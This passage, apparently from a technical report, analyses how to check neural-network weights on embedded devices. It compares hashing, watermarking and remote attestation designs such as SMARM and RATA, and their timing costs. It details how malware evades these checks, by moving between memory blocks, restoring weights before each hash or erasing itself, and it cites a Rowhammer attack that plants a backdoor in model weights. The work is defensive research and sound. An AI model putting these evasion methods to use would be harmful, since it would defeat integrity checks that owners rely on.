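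Watermarking also changes the model itself, which hashing does not. Lyu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Difference Contraction Watermarking for Static Deep Neural Networks*, regard the permanent damage from ordinary watermarks as incompatible with integrity authentication, and propose a reversible method that lets the owner restore the original weights.

| Method | Locates damage to | Repair | Separate storage | Altered data passes |
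|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 hash | – | From a copy | 32 bytes | Practically never |
| 128 block hashes | 4 KB | From a copy, or one block by XOR | 4 KB, or 8 KB with the XOR block | Practically never |
| NeuNAC | A block | No | Key | Sometimes |
| DeepiSign-G | – | No | Key | About 1 in 16 for one random weight |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 | One weight | Approximate | Key | About 1 in a million |

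In their survey, Gao and colleagues call for a better comparison of white-box watermarks with cryptographic methods. For the camera, block hashes are the better choice because they detect every change to the bytes they read, work with weights of any precision and need less than 1% extra storage.

Watermarks are still useful for establishing whose model this is and how it has been modified. MPAI (2026), a standards body for AI-based data coding, treats them this way in its specification for neural network traceability, which gives fine-tuning, pruning and quantising as examples of modifications. MPAI's earlier *Neural Network Watermarking* does describe a fragile watermark that detects or locates changes. But one of MPAI's tracing methods, No-Constraint Traceability, takes a fingerprint from randomly selected weights and uses their positions as the key. If such a fingerprint covered 1% of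 the camera's weights, it would almost certainly detect a retrained model, in which most weights differ, but it would miss a single altered weight 99 times out of 100.

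## Whether a separate check leaves the service undisturbed

Hashing the weights on a separate schedule avoids most of the repeated work, but the assumed camera has only one core, which the hash must share with the service. How much the check disturbs the service depends on how long each piece of the check occupies the core and whether the check can safely release the core before it finishes.

### Fitting a check between two frames

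The camera finishes processing each frame 80 ms after it arrives, which leaves 20 ms before the next one. Suppose it then runs five test queries in a row, about as many as PublicCheck or Michscan needs. The queries take 400 ms, so they end 480 ms after the first frame arrived. The camera misses the frames due at 100, 200, 300 and 400 ms and is ready again for the one at 500 ms. If it instead runs one query after each of five processed frames, each query is still running when the next frame arrives, so the camera misses five frames.

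The 51 ms hash can pause, so the camera can spread it over three successive gaps between frames without missing a frame. If the hash must run without interruption, it finishes at 131 ms and the camera misses the frame due at 100 ms.

The camera could also store the waiting frames and process them late, catching up by 20 ms with every frame. After five queries in a row, it would need room for four images, about 110 KB at 96 by 96 pixels in colour.

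| Check | Frames missed | Frames late, if the camera stores them |
|---|---|---|
| Five queries in a row | 4 | 19, by up to 380 ms |
| Five queries, one at a time | 5 | 15, by up to 60 ms |
| Full hash in one piece | 1 | 2, by up to 31 ms |
| Full hash in pieces | 0 | 0 |

The gaps between frames add up to 12 seconds a minute, 30 times the computing time that five queries need. The queries still don't fit, because each one runs for 80 ms without a break and no single gap is that long.

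### Letting a query pause

A developer can remove that obstacle by giving the test queries their own interpreter, their own arena and a thread with lower priority than the camera's real work. A real-time operating system, which switches between tasks according to their priority, then pauses the test whenever a frame arrives and resumes it in the next gap. Each query uses the spare time of four frames, so five queries take 20 frames, or two seconds, without causing the camera to miss any frames.

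This requires a second arena as large as the first. For MobileNetV2, the two arenas would take up about 2 MB, twice the internal SRAM of the largest boards in the table by Le and colleagues. A smaller model with a 150 KB arena would need 300 KB, which is too much for the boards with 256 KB but not for the larger ones.

An interpreter that could pause between layers would need less memory, because it would have to keep only the outputs that later layers will read. For example, if a layer produces 16 feature maps of 48 by 48 bytes and no earlier output is still in use, the device can copy 36 KB out of the arena, process the frame there and copy the data back. But the runtime that David and colleagues describe runs the whole model in one blocking call, so a developer would have to add the ability to pause. Pausing would also work only if no single layer takes longer than the gap between frames.

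Neither method helps a check based on power traces, which requires that nothing else run on the chip. On a chip with an NPU, the problem may not arise. If the camera's model ran in 8 ms, as MobileNetV2 does on the NPU that Fanariotis and colleagues measured, eleven test queries would fit between two frames.

### How long a hash takes on a real microcontroller

The assumed hashing speed of 10 MB per second is high for a small chip. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) reports that a Cortex-M33 microcontroller at 110 MHz took 490 ms to hash 512 KB in 1 KB blocks, or about 1.1 MB per second. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar speed on the same type of core, where hashing 256 KB held up the operating system for 202 to 238 ms.

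If the camera hashed at that speed, an uninterrupted pass would make it miss five frames, one more than five queries in a row would. If the pass were split up and run in the spare time of each frame, it would take 25 frames, or two and a half seconds, without missing a frame. The hash therefore keeps its advantage over queries only if it can be interrupted.

### Memory bandwidth and energy

On a single core, the hash and the inference never read memory at the same time. At most, the hash evicts some of the model's data from a cache, and the next inference has to fetch it again.

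The check and the inference compete for memory bandwidth when a second core or another circuit reads the weights during inference. Reading 10 MB per second would take up 4 to 15% of the bandwidth of the four microcontrollers that Zhang and colleagues measured. In the worst case, where the inference spends all its time waiting for memory, it would take 94 ms instead of 80 ms, which still fits into the camera's 100 ms. A slower check would disturb the inference less, since reading the weights once every 13 seconds takes only about 40 KB per second.

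Energy use on the same core is roughly proportional to computing time. Five queries a minute would add 0.8% to the camera's daily computing time, and one hash a minute would add 0.1%. Hashing in all the spare time would add 25%. The same checks add proportionally more to the pump monitor's work because it runs only one inference a minute. Five queries a minute would add five times its normal computing time, and one hash a minute would add about two thirds.

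### What can happen during an interruption

If a hash pauses to let other tasks run, malware may also run during the pause and move to avoid detection. Suppose malware occupies block 100 of the camera's 128 blocks and the hash reads them in order. When the hash pauses after reading block 10, the malware copies itself into block 10 and restores the original contents of block 100. The hash then reads the original contents of blocks 11 to 128, so its final value is correct even though the malware was in memory throughout.

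The measurement in this example lacks temporal consistency, which means it does not reflect the state of memory at any single moment. It combines an early reading of block 10 with a late reading of block 100, and the two blocks were never clean at the same time. Malware can also erase itself before the hash reaches it.

Designers of remote attestation have usually prevented this with an atomic measurement, a reading of memory that nothing else on the device may interrupt. This stops the malware from acting during the measurement, but it also stops the service. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) gives a measurement time of 7 seconds on an 8 MHz device with 10 KB of RAM. If that measurement covers only the RAM, the 16 KB of flash on an MSP430G2553 would take another 11 seconds at the same rate.

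### Measuring on the device's own schedule

In ordinary attestation the outside verifier decides when the device has to stop. ERASMUS separates the measurement from the request. Every T_M seconds, protected code on the device hashes the memory and stores a record,

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩,

which holds the time t, the hash of the memory at that time, and an authentication code over both that requires the secret key K. The verifier collects the records every T_C seconds. The device keeps the latest n records in a ring of n slots, so it overwrites none before collection as long as T_C is at most n·T_M. The records can lie in ordinary memory. Malware can delete or damage them, which the verifier will notice, but it can't forge them because only the protected code can read K.

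Collecting records takes almost no time. On a 1 GHz board, Carpent and colleagues measured 0.015 ms for collection and 285.6 ms for hashing 10 MB on request. An owner with several devices can also stagger their schedules so that, for instance, two cameras watching the same door never measure at the same time.

The scheduled measurement is still atomic, and Carpent and colleagues concede that ERASMUS doesn't solve the problem for a device with a strict timetable. They suggest that the device either plan measurements around its urgent tasks or abort a measurement when an urgent task needs to run and repeat it before the end of a longer window. Malware could abort every measurement in the same way, so the verifier needs a rule for which reasons for aborting to accept. Scheduling is enough for the pump monitor, which has almost a minute between readings, but the camera has no 51 ms gap for a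 measurement while it is filming.

### How an atomic measurement makes the clock slow

A long atomic measurement can disturb the service even after the measurement has ended. Joia Neto and colleagues studied this on chips with TrustZone-M, an ARM security feature that splits a microcontroller's software into a Secure World and a Non-Secure World, which share one core. The operating system and application run in the Non-Secure World, and code in the Secure World can switch off their interrupts while it measures memory.

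Many real-time operating systems keep time by counting interrupts from a timer, called ticks. If a tick occurs while interrupts are off, the chip sets a single bit to remember it. A second tick finds the bit already set and leaves no trace. When an atomic section of length A begins φ after the last tick, and ticks are T apart, the number of lost ticks is therefore

max(0, ⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1),

which for sections longer than a tick averages A/T − 1. With one tick per millisecond, an atomic hash of 51 ms would cost the camera about 50 ticks. If it ran once a minute, the camera's clock would lose 72 seconds a day.

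The error affects everything the operating system schedules. Joia Neto and colleagues tested a motor-speed controller that should run every 20 ms, on a system with clock ticks 0.1 ms apart. Atomic services that froze the controller for two ticks, 100 times a second, made its schedule slip by about 100 ms over ten seconds. The mean speed error rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second. In a second test, of a motor-position controller, a single 19 ms freeze made the controller miss its next scheduled run, which moved the shaft up to 3.2 degrees off course. The application received no error message in either test.

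One remedy is for the Secure World to handle the ticks itself during the measurement, then wake the tasks and advance the timers that should have responded to them. This kept the clock correct to within one tick in all the reported tests and required no change to the operating system. A frame that arrives during an atomic hash is still late, because the remedy corrects the clock but doesn't recover the time the measurement took.

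### Measuring the blocks in a secret order

The formula also shows that an atomic section shorter than one tick loses no ticks. Dividing the measurement into short atomic pieces would therefore protect both the clock and the camera's frames, but it would also let malware move in the gaps between them.

*Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (2018), by the ERASMUS team, presents SMARM, which makes it risky for malware to move during a check by hiding the order in which memory is hashed. The device divides its memory into n blocks and shuffles their order using a secret key and the verifier's latest challenge. It turns interrupts off while hashing each block and allows them between blocks. The verifier also has the key, so it can work out the order and the expected result. Malware can count how many blocks the device has hashed but can't tell which ones.

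#### The chance of escape

Suppose the malware fits into one block and jumps to a randomly chosen block after each measurement. Whichever block comes next, the malware is in it with a probability of 1/n. To escape, it has to survive n such steps, so its chance is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

This gives 32% for 4 blocks and 36.7% for 512, approaching 1/e (36.8%) as n grows. Malware that stays put cannot escape, because the device reads every block once. If it moves only once, halfway through, its chance of escaping is 25%, because it has a one-half chance of being undetected until then and a one-half chance of landing in a block that the device has already read. Moving every time raises the chance to about 37%, which *SMARM+* gives as the figure for the best strategy.

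A verifier can't accept a check that misses more than a third of infections, so the device repeats the pass, using a new order each time. After seven passes, the malware's chance of escape is e⁻⁷, or 0.09%. Seven passes would take the camera 18 frames' worth of spare time at the assumed speed, and about 17 seconds at the speed measured on the Cortex-M33. Larger malware is less likely to escape. If it occupies four blocks, each step finds it with a probability of 4/n, and it survives one pass with a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

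The calculation assumes that malware can move instantly and without wearing out the memory, which is reasonable in RAM but not in flash. At the nRF52840's write speed, filling one 4 KB block and restoring another would take 84 ms, not counting the erasures. Malware that did this after each of 128 blocks would lengthen the pass by almost 11 seconds, which a verifier with a time limit would detect. At one pass a minute, it would also wear out flash rated for 10,000 write cycles in three or four days.

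#### What SMARM+ adds

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon do not change the 37% or the seven passes, but they are the first to test SMARM alongside a real-time task. The original prototype depended on a formally verified operating-system kernel that small devices rarely use, so they moved the secret order and the key into TrustZone-M's Secure World. They then measured how often a task ran during a check, as a fraction of how often it ran when the check left interrupts on.

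With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, this fraction stayed close to 1. With 2,048 bytes, it fell to about 0.55 to 0.75, depending on the operating system and the task. With 4,096 bytes, it was about 0.3, even for a task that should run only ten times a second.

That last result is strange, since hashing 4,096 bytes took less than 4 ms and the task had 100 ms between runs. Lost clock ticks would explain it. If the operating system counted one tick per millisecond, its clock would advance by only one tick during each atomic block of 3.76 ms. The clock and every task that relies on it would then run at 27% of their proper speed. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon measured 0.27 on one of their two operating systems. A block of 1,024 bytes takes 0.96 ms, just under one tick, which fits the block size at which the problem starts.

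They describe the lost ticks as a separate problem and don't report the tick rate, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, 1,024 bytes is not a general limit. A faster chip could use larger blocks, and so could a device that runs a slow task and has the clock correction by Joia Neto and colleagues. On the camera, a 4 KB block takes 0.4 ms at the assumed speed, so a clock with 1 ms ticks would lose none.

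SMARM+ also reduces the protected memory needed for the secret order. Storing the order of n blocks takes n·⌈log₂ n⌉ bits, which is 576 bytes for 512 blocks of 1 KB but 13 KB for 8,192 blocks of 64 bytes. One variant stores only a bitmap of finished blocks, draws a random number r and searches the bitmap for the r-th unfinished block. The other encrypts a counter with a cipher whose outputs are always valid block numbers, so every block comes up exactly once without a stored list. The table shows the results for 1 KB blocks, with the energy for the whole board.

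| How the device keeps the order | Protected memory | Time per pass | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, as in SMARM | 576 bytes | 490 ms | 145 mJ |
| Bitmap of finished blocks | 64 bytes | 526 ms | 153 mJ |
| Encrypted counter | 16 bytes | 726 ms | 221 mJ |

With 64-byte blocks, searching the bitmap becomes so slow that a pass takes 9.3 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for the encrypted counter and 0.6 seconds for the full list. The camera's 128 blocks need a list of only 112 bytes, so plain SMARM would be enough. Saving space matters more on a device with a lot of memory, or when other services need the Secure World's RAM.

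### Interruptions that do no harm

An interruption endangers a measurement only if it lets untrusted code run. *ASAP* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2022) applies this observation to a related problem, proof of execution, which means showing that a particular piece of code ran from start to finish. The earlier design it builds on, APEX, treats any interrupt as a violation. In the paper's example, a syringe pump starts an injection, sets a timer, sleeps, and stops when the timer wakes it. Under APEX, the processor would have to stay awake and count the time itself, and it couldn't react if the patient pressed the cancel button.

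ASAP places the code that handles permitted interrupts inside the memory region that the proof covers. The hardware monitors where the processor is executing, so the proof remains valid if an interrupt leads to code inside the region. If it leads anywhere else, the hardware clears a one-bit flag and the verifier rejects the proof. The hardware also clears the flag if anything changes the table that tells the processor where to find the code for each interrupt. None of this slows the program down, and ASAP adds less circuitry than APEX. However, chips already in the field lack the circuitry that ASAP needs.

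*ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) does something similar on existing chips with TrustZone-M. It protects control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes through its code. When an interrupt arrives, a small dispatcher in the Secure World saves the state of the interrupted program, lets the untrusted code run, and verifies that the program resumes at the right place. The same method would also protect the running value of a paused hash. But it protects only the state of the interrupted task, so malware could still change a block that the hash has already read.

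Weights allow a more direct solution because inference only reads them. If protected code can block all writes to the weights while it hashes them piece by piece, the camera can process frames between pieces and no software can change the weights until the hash is finished. The measurement is then temporally consistent without being atomic. This wouldn't work as well for working memory, which the application has to write to constantly. It also assumes a chip on which malware can't lift the block. An owner with such a chip might as well keep the block in place between checks and lift it only for updates. That would stop software from altering the weights at other times, but it wouldn't prevent bit flips.

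### Giving the check its own hardware

Many cheap chips have a second core that the application doesn't use. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, reserves the second core of the ESP32, a popular Wi-Fi microcontroller, for the check and leaves the other core to the real-time task.

The verifier sends a random number, and the spare core hashes the device's code and data 100 times, starting the first round from that number and each later round from the previous result. This takes one second, and the verifier sends the next random number before the second is over, so the core checks continuously. Instead of a secret key, the check relies on the hardware being unable to compute the chain any faster, even with both cores, because each step of the hash needs the previous result. The verifier treats a late reply as a sign of compromise. A gateway also has to watch the network, or the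 malware could pass the work to a faster computer.

The check chains 100 rounds because Wi-Fi delays vary. Surminski and colleagues timed the rounds on the chip at a total of 1,000.004 ms every time, but the replies reached the verifier after 1,020 to 1,219 ms. With a single 10 ms round, the network delay would have hidden any delay that malware caused.

The core hashes while untrusted code runs next to it, so this measurement isn't atomic either. It is protected because flash is slow to erase. Erasing one sector on the test board takes about 50 ms, and the core reads the entire memory every 10 ms, so malware can't make a change in flash and undo it between two readings. This protection depends on the speed of the ESP32's built-in hashing circuit. The camera's 51 ms per pass would leave no margin, and the speed measured on the Cortex-M33 would give malware plenty of time. Weights in RAM don't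 have this protection, because malware can rewrite them in microseconds.

The effect on the service was small in the tests. On a syringe pump, the current rose by 1.3%, from 46.2 to 46.8 mA, but 46 mA is a high baseline, and the same 0.6 mA would matter more to a sensor that mostly sleeps. Surminski and colleagues also report that the two cores almost never interfered with each other, which they explain by noting that most embedded programs mainly switch pins on and off and rarely use memory. A neural network, however, reads its weights from memory on every inference. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the check won't slow inference on the camera, and developers would need to measure inference times with the check running to find out. The check also occupies a core that the developer might otherwise have used to speed up inference.

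A direct memory access (DMA) controller is a circuit that copies data between memory and other parts of a device, so a processor core doesn't have to fetch the data. *New Remote Attestation Solution for Embedded Devices* (Giesen, 2023) presents DMA'n'Play, which reads memory this way and so suits devices with real-time constraints. Another version is a small device that plugs into the one under test and is intended to keep malware from detecting whether a check is in progress. The fetched data must still be hashed. If the camera's only core does the hashing, DMA saves very little processor time, so DMA is most useful with a hashing circuit or an external checker. The copying also uses memory bandwidth.

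Some chips already contain debugging circuits that can serve as checkers. *RAP-Track*, by Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, uses a chip's trace hardware to record a program's path as it runs, which avoids the delays of recording it in software. The recorded path can reveal an attack on the code around the model, but an altered weight usually leaves the path unchanged, because the same multiplications run with different numbers.

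### Altered weights don't have to hide

The attestation research assumes that an attacker is active on the device during the check, but often there is no attacker. After a memory fault, an electromagnetic pulse or a technician's mistake with a file, nothing on the device reacts to the hash, and the wrong values stay in place until somebody reloads the model. A hash that reads the blocks in a fixed order and pauses for every frame will find them. If a weight changes in a block that the hash has just read, the next pass will find the change. In these cases the camera can run the check without missing a frame, and an atomic measurement would add nothing.

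Malware that alters weights is a harder case, but it has little reason to move them, because a weight has an effect only at the address the network reads it from, whereas code can run from any free block. The malware would instead restore the approved values whenever the hash is about to read them.

On a single core, malware can escape more easily by restoring the weights than by moving. The hash and the inference take turns, so malware that gets control at each change can restore the weights before the hash reads them and alter them again before the next frame. SMARM's secret order doesn't help, because the malware doesn't need to know which block comes next, and its chance of escape rises from 37% to 100%. Restoring or altering a few weights in RAM takes microseconds. In flash, restoring even one weight may require erasing and rewriting a whole block, which takes longer than the camera's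 20 ms.

The malware itself still has to be stored somewhere. If the check covers the program memory as well as the weights, each pass has SMARM's 63% chance of detecting malware stored there. A check of the weights alone would miss it, so a designer who expects malware should hash the code too, even if the owner cares only about the model.

Separate hardware makes the switching trick much riskier because it can read the weights during an inference, when the altered weights have to be in place. Suppose the alteration sits in one block and the malware puts it in place only while the layer that uses it is running, for 3 ms in every 100 ms. A circuit that reads the blocks continuously, in a new secret order each time, then has a 3% chance of catching the alteration on each pass. If a pass takes 51 ms, the chance of the alteration going undetected for 100 passes, or about five seconds, is below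 5%. A retrained model differs from the approved one in nearly every block, so almost any block the circuit reads while that model is in place will expose it.

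## How much harm can pass between a check and the next use

A check that never delays a frame can report an alteration too late to prevent harm, because the camera keeps acting on the altered model's outputs until the check raises an alarm. How long this lasts depends on how often the check reads the altered bytes and how soon it can compare them with a reference value.

### Three frames or six

Suppose the camera hashes its weights for 17 ms in every gap between frames, so that it reads each of its 128 blocks once every 0.3 s. If it has a reference value for each block, it raises the alarm the next time it reads a block with an altered weight. In the worst case, the weight changes just after the camera has read its block, and the camera processes three frames with the altered weight before raising the alarm 0.3 s later. The average delay is 0.15 s.

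With a single hash for the whole model, the camera can't compare anything until the pass ends. If a weight in the first block changes just after the camera has read it, the current pass still gives the correct hash, and the mismatch appears only at the end of the next pass. A check that reads at a steady pace, for instance on a second core, can therefore take almost two passes to raise the alarm, which is nearly 0.6 s or six frames. The camera detects the change slightly sooner because it reads only in the gaps. Its second pass ends 0.52 s after the change, by which time it has processed five frames.

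The table compares these windows with those of other checks on the camera. The windows for the queries are correct only if at least one of the five test inputs reveals the alteration.

| Check | Longest time to the alarm | Frames processed with altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| In-line check, output held until it passes | 0.1 s | None that leave the device |
| Hash in every gap, one reference per block | 0.3 s | 3 |
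| Hash in every gap, one reference in total | 0.52 s | 5 |
| Five queries in a second interpreter, run in the gaps | 2.3 s | 23 |
| One 4 KB block in every gap, one reference per block | 12.8 s | 128 |
| Five queries in a row, once a minute | 1 minute | About 600 |

At the slower hashing speed measured on the Cortex-M33, the window with block references grows to 2.5 s, about as long as the window for the queries in a second interpreter.

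### Gaps in synchronous checks

The in-line check stops altered answers from leaving the device only if the weights don't change between the check and the computation. Even synchronous checks have this check-to-use gap, which security researchers call TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

A test query leaves the most obvious gap, because the weights can change between the test and the next real frame even if the service waits for the query to finish.

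Hashing all the weights before every inference leaves a shorter gap. On the camera, the hash would take 51 ms and the inference another 80 ms, so it would process fewer than eight frames per second. If the camera hashes and uses the weights in the same order, the gap between check and use is about 51 ms for the first weights and about 80 ms for the last. Hashing each layer just before computing with it shortens the gap. In a model with 20 equal layers, each layer would take 2.6 ms to hash and 4 ms to compute, so the gap would be at most 6.6 ms for any weight. HASHTAG, which hashes layers alongside the inference, has a gap whenever it reads a layer before the network does.

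*BridgeHammer* (2026) measures how long it takes to hash weights just before use. In the attack it describes, a program on the processor uses Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in weights that the processor shares with an integrated GPU. As a defence, the device computes a SHA-256 hash of the buffers that the GPU is about to read, and aborts the request if the hash is wrong. This took 2.42 ms for a ResNet-20 with 262 KiB of weights, 111 ms for a VGG-16 with 14.3 MiB and 206 ms for a ResNet-50 with 24.3 MiB. But the prototype runs this check only once, when the owner deploys the model, so it would miss any later bit flip. Repeating the check before every inference would add 206 ms to each answer from the ResNet-50.

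The check may also read a different copy from the one the model uses. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes a compromised device that saves a copy of the correct code and returns it when the verifier asks, while running other code. The usual countermeasure, according to the review, is a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends and the device has to include in its hash. A nonce stops the device from replaying an old answer, but malware that controls the hashing code can still compute a new answer from the saved copy. The hashing code therefore has to run where malware can't change it and read the copy in use.

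The gap between check and use is simple to close when a model loads. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the loader hashes the weights in memory and passes those same bytes to the runtime without opening the file again, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. During inference, a circuit such as SANAI closes most of the remaining gap by checking the weights on their way from memory to the accelerator.

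### Alterations that end before the next check

The exposure windows in the table apply to alterations that stay in place. In transient tampering, the attacker undoes the alteration before the next check and may never set off an alarm.

To work out how often this succeeds, suppose the check reads the altered block at regular intervals of length P, the alteration lasts for a time d, and the attacker doesn't know when the readings take place. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a study of contests between attackers and defenders, calls such a schedule periodic with random phase. The defender acts at a fixed interval but chooses the first moment uniformly at random from one interval.

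When the alteration begins, the time until the next reading is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to P. The check misses the alteration if this time is longer than d. For d shorter than P, the probability of a miss is therefore

(P − d)/P = 1 − d/P,

and for longer alterations it is zero. An alteration of 0.1 s against readings every 0.3 s escapes two times out of three. If the attacker repeats it ten times at unrelated moments, the chance that all ten escape is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

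The formula applies to a change within one block. If the attacker replaces the whole model for 0.1 s, the camera hashes about a third of the blocks in that time, and any of them will reveal the replacement. As the last section explained, malware on the camera's only core can avoid detection by restoring the weights just before each hash runs. The formula doesn't hold in that case because the phase is not random.

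### What random timing gains

An attacker who knows the schedule can begin an alteration just after one check and end it before the next. Any alteration shorter than P then goes undetected, so the miss probability in the example rises from two thirds to one. Starting the schedule at a random time gives little protection against an attacker who can observe the checks, because a single check reveals the times of all later ones.

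Researchers have studied this problem with FlipIt, a game in which two players secretly take control of a shared resource from each other. According to *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016), RSA's laboratory proposed the game in 2012 after an attack on the company. If neither player receives any information during the game, and one moves periodically with a random starting phase, the other's best response is also to move periodically with a random starting phase. The result is only an analogy here, since a move in FlipIt recovers the resource at once, while an integrity check only reports a problem. It does show that a periodic schedule is reasonable as long as the attacker can't observe it.

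*PowerAlert* (2017) describes an integrity checker that measures a computer's power use, and adapts the game to checks that take time and sometimes fail. The checks come at random intervals, each drawn independently from the same distribution. The paper proves that the best attack timing is then the same at every moment, so studying earlier checks doesn't help the attacker.

How much randomness helps depends on the distribution of the intervals between checks. With an exponential distribution, the time since the last check doesn't help predict when the next one will come, and the probability of missing an alteration that lasts d is e^(−d/P), where P is now the average interval. The table shows the chance that a 0.1 s alteration goes undetected when checks are 0.3 s apart on average.

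| Intervals between readings | Attacker starts at a random moment | Attacker starts just after a reading | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 s | 67% | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Random, evenly distributed from 0 to 0.6 s | 69% | 83% | 0.6 s |
| Random, exponential | 72% | 72% | No limit |

Random timing is slightly worse against an attacker who knows nothing about the schedule, but much better against one who has watched the checks. It also lengthens the exposure window for alterations that stay in place. With exponential intervals, there is a 3.6% chance that a full second passes without a check.

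A secret block order, as in SMARM, is a better choice for the camera. The camera can keep hashing in every gap, but the attacker doesn't know in which gap the altered block will be checked. An alteration lasting 0.1 s escapes detection about two thirds of the time, even if the attacker knows exactly when each pass begins. In the worst case, the block comes first in one pass and last in the next, so almost 0.6 s passes between its checks.

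An integrity check can miss malware that has advance warning. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that a verifier's request arrives over a channel the malware may control, so the malware can erase itself when it sees the request. ERASMUS avoids the request by letting the device measure itself, but malware can still act between measurements.

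More frequent measurements soon use up the processor. To catch every transient alteration, the time between measurements has to be shorter than the fastest attack. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon take an attack of one million clock cycles as an example. Attesting 4 KB on a small 8 MHz chip takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second, so the application gets at most

1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%

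of the processor's time. Some attacks, such as switching a single output pin, need far fewer cycles. The camera couldn't guarantee to catch even a 0.1 s alteration to one block. It would have to hash all the weights within every 0.1 s, using 51% of the processor, and inference already uses 80%.

### Recording when memory last changed

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon use RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance) to detect changes made between checks. A small circuit records when memory was last written to, so memory doesn't have to be measured more often. Malware can restore the original bytes, but the circuit records that write too.

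The circuit monitors the signals that the processor and the DMA controller use to access memory. When either writes to the protected region, the first version of RATA copies the current time into a record that no software can change. Any attempt to write to the record resets the chip. The device includes the record in the memory it hashes with a secret key during attestation, so malware can't send the verifier a false time. A restart also updates the record, which reveals an attacker who reprograms the flash through a cable.

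This version needs a trustworthy clock, which *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) notes is usually missing on small devices. The second version uses the verifier's requests to mark time instead. Suppose the owner numbers the requests and the record holds 12. On Monday the owner sends request 17, and the device replies with the correct hash and the record 12, meaning that nothing has written to the memory since request 12. On Tuesday malware changes the weights and then restores them. When request 18 arrives on Wednesday, the circuit copies 18 into the record because a write has occurred. The hash is still correct, but the record shows that something wrote to the memory between Monday and Wednesday.

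The device must verify that each request comes from the owner, or malware could send an old number and reset the record. The numbers must also never repeat. A single bit marking memory as changed would not be enough, because malware could get past it within two requests.

#### Guarantee and cost

The guarantee covers an attacker who controls all the software on the device. The verifier picks a starting time, and the attacker wins if the verifier accepts an answer even though the memory differed from the approved contents at any moment since then. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, provided that VRASED, the attestation design they build on, is secure. They also use a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, to prove that the circuit follows its rules.

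The RATA prototype extends an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller, on an FPGA. Including VRASED's hardware, the version with a clock needs 1.4% more logic and 1.4% more registers than the unmodified processor. The version without a clock needs 3.8% more logic and 4.8% more registers. The extra memory is 16 or 64 bytes. Neither version slows attestation.

RATA can even make attestation faster. Once the verifier has a correct hash of the whole memory, later checks only have to authenticate the 32-byte record, as long as that record hasn't changed. On the test chip, this was about ten times as fast as attesting 4 KB, and the speedup grows with memory size. For the camera, it would replace a 51 ms hash with one that takes microseconds plus a fixed overhead.

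RATA reveals an alteration at the next check, but doesn't prevent it or stop the service. If the owner checks once a day, the camera can act on altered weights for almost a day before the owner finds out. The shortcut makes it practical to check every second. But RATA needs a new chip, and it covers program memory. Weights stored in flash next to the program could be covered, but the published design ignores changes to data memory, so it wouldn't cover a model in RAM.

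#### Would RATA notice a bit flip?

RATA's definition of a modification settles this. The circuit treats address x as modified when

(the processor's write signal is on and its address is x) or (DMA is active and its address is x).

A laser or an electromagnetic pulse changes a stored bit without using either set of signals. Rowhammer flips a bit through memory accesses, but none of them writes to that bit's address. In both cases, neither condition is true, so the record stays the same. This doesn't contradict De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's proof, because their threat model excludes induced hardware faults.

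Full attestation would still detect a flip that remains in memory, because the hash covers the actual contents. The 32-byte shortcut would miss it, because the record shows no change and the device skips checking the weights until a write or a restart updates the record. On a camera that runs for months without restarting, the flip could go undetected for that long.

RATA's record misses bit flips that no write caused, and error-correcting memory does not catch all of them, since clustered flips can get past it. Rahaman and colleagues warn in their work on BARE-AI that such clusters can also overwhelm scrubbing, in which hardware regularly reads memory and corrects errors. A designer who uses RATA should therefore also hash the weights in the background to find these flips. The record would still reveal software that changes the weights and then restores them.

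#### Several devices

Malware can also escape detection by moving to another device. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) distinguishes the gap between two checks of one device from the gap between checks of different devices on a network. ERASMUS allows two cameras to be measured at different times, which creates the second kind of gap. The paper's protocol, TRAIN, tries to close this gap by starting attestation on all devices at the same time.

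An owner can also use RATA's records of when memory last changed to check whether two devices were clean at the same time. Suppose camera A's memory has not changed since 9:00 when the owner sends it a request at 12:00, and camera B's has not changed since 11:00 when the owner sends it a request at 12:05. If both answers are valid, both cameras were clean from 11:00 to 12:00. If B's memory last changed at 12:02 instead, the periods in which the cameras were known to be clean don't overlap, and malware could have moved from one to the other.

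### When late detection is acceptable

A window of three frames does little harm if the owner can undo what the camera did in that time. A camera that counts visitors can keep its last three images, about 81 KB, and process them again after the owner restores the model. But a camera that unlocks a door when it recognises a face may let someone in on its first wrong answer, before a check detects the fault.

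#### Holding outputs until the verdict

If an action can't be undone, the device can keep running inferences but hold back the outputs until a check is complete. *Scalable Cloud Security via Asynchronous Virtual Machine Introspection*, by Rajasekaran, Ni and colleagues, describes this approach for virtual machines in a data centre. The machine keeps running while a separate program scans it for attacks, but its network packets and disk writes wait in a buffer until the scan is complete. This limits the damage an attack can do outside the machine.

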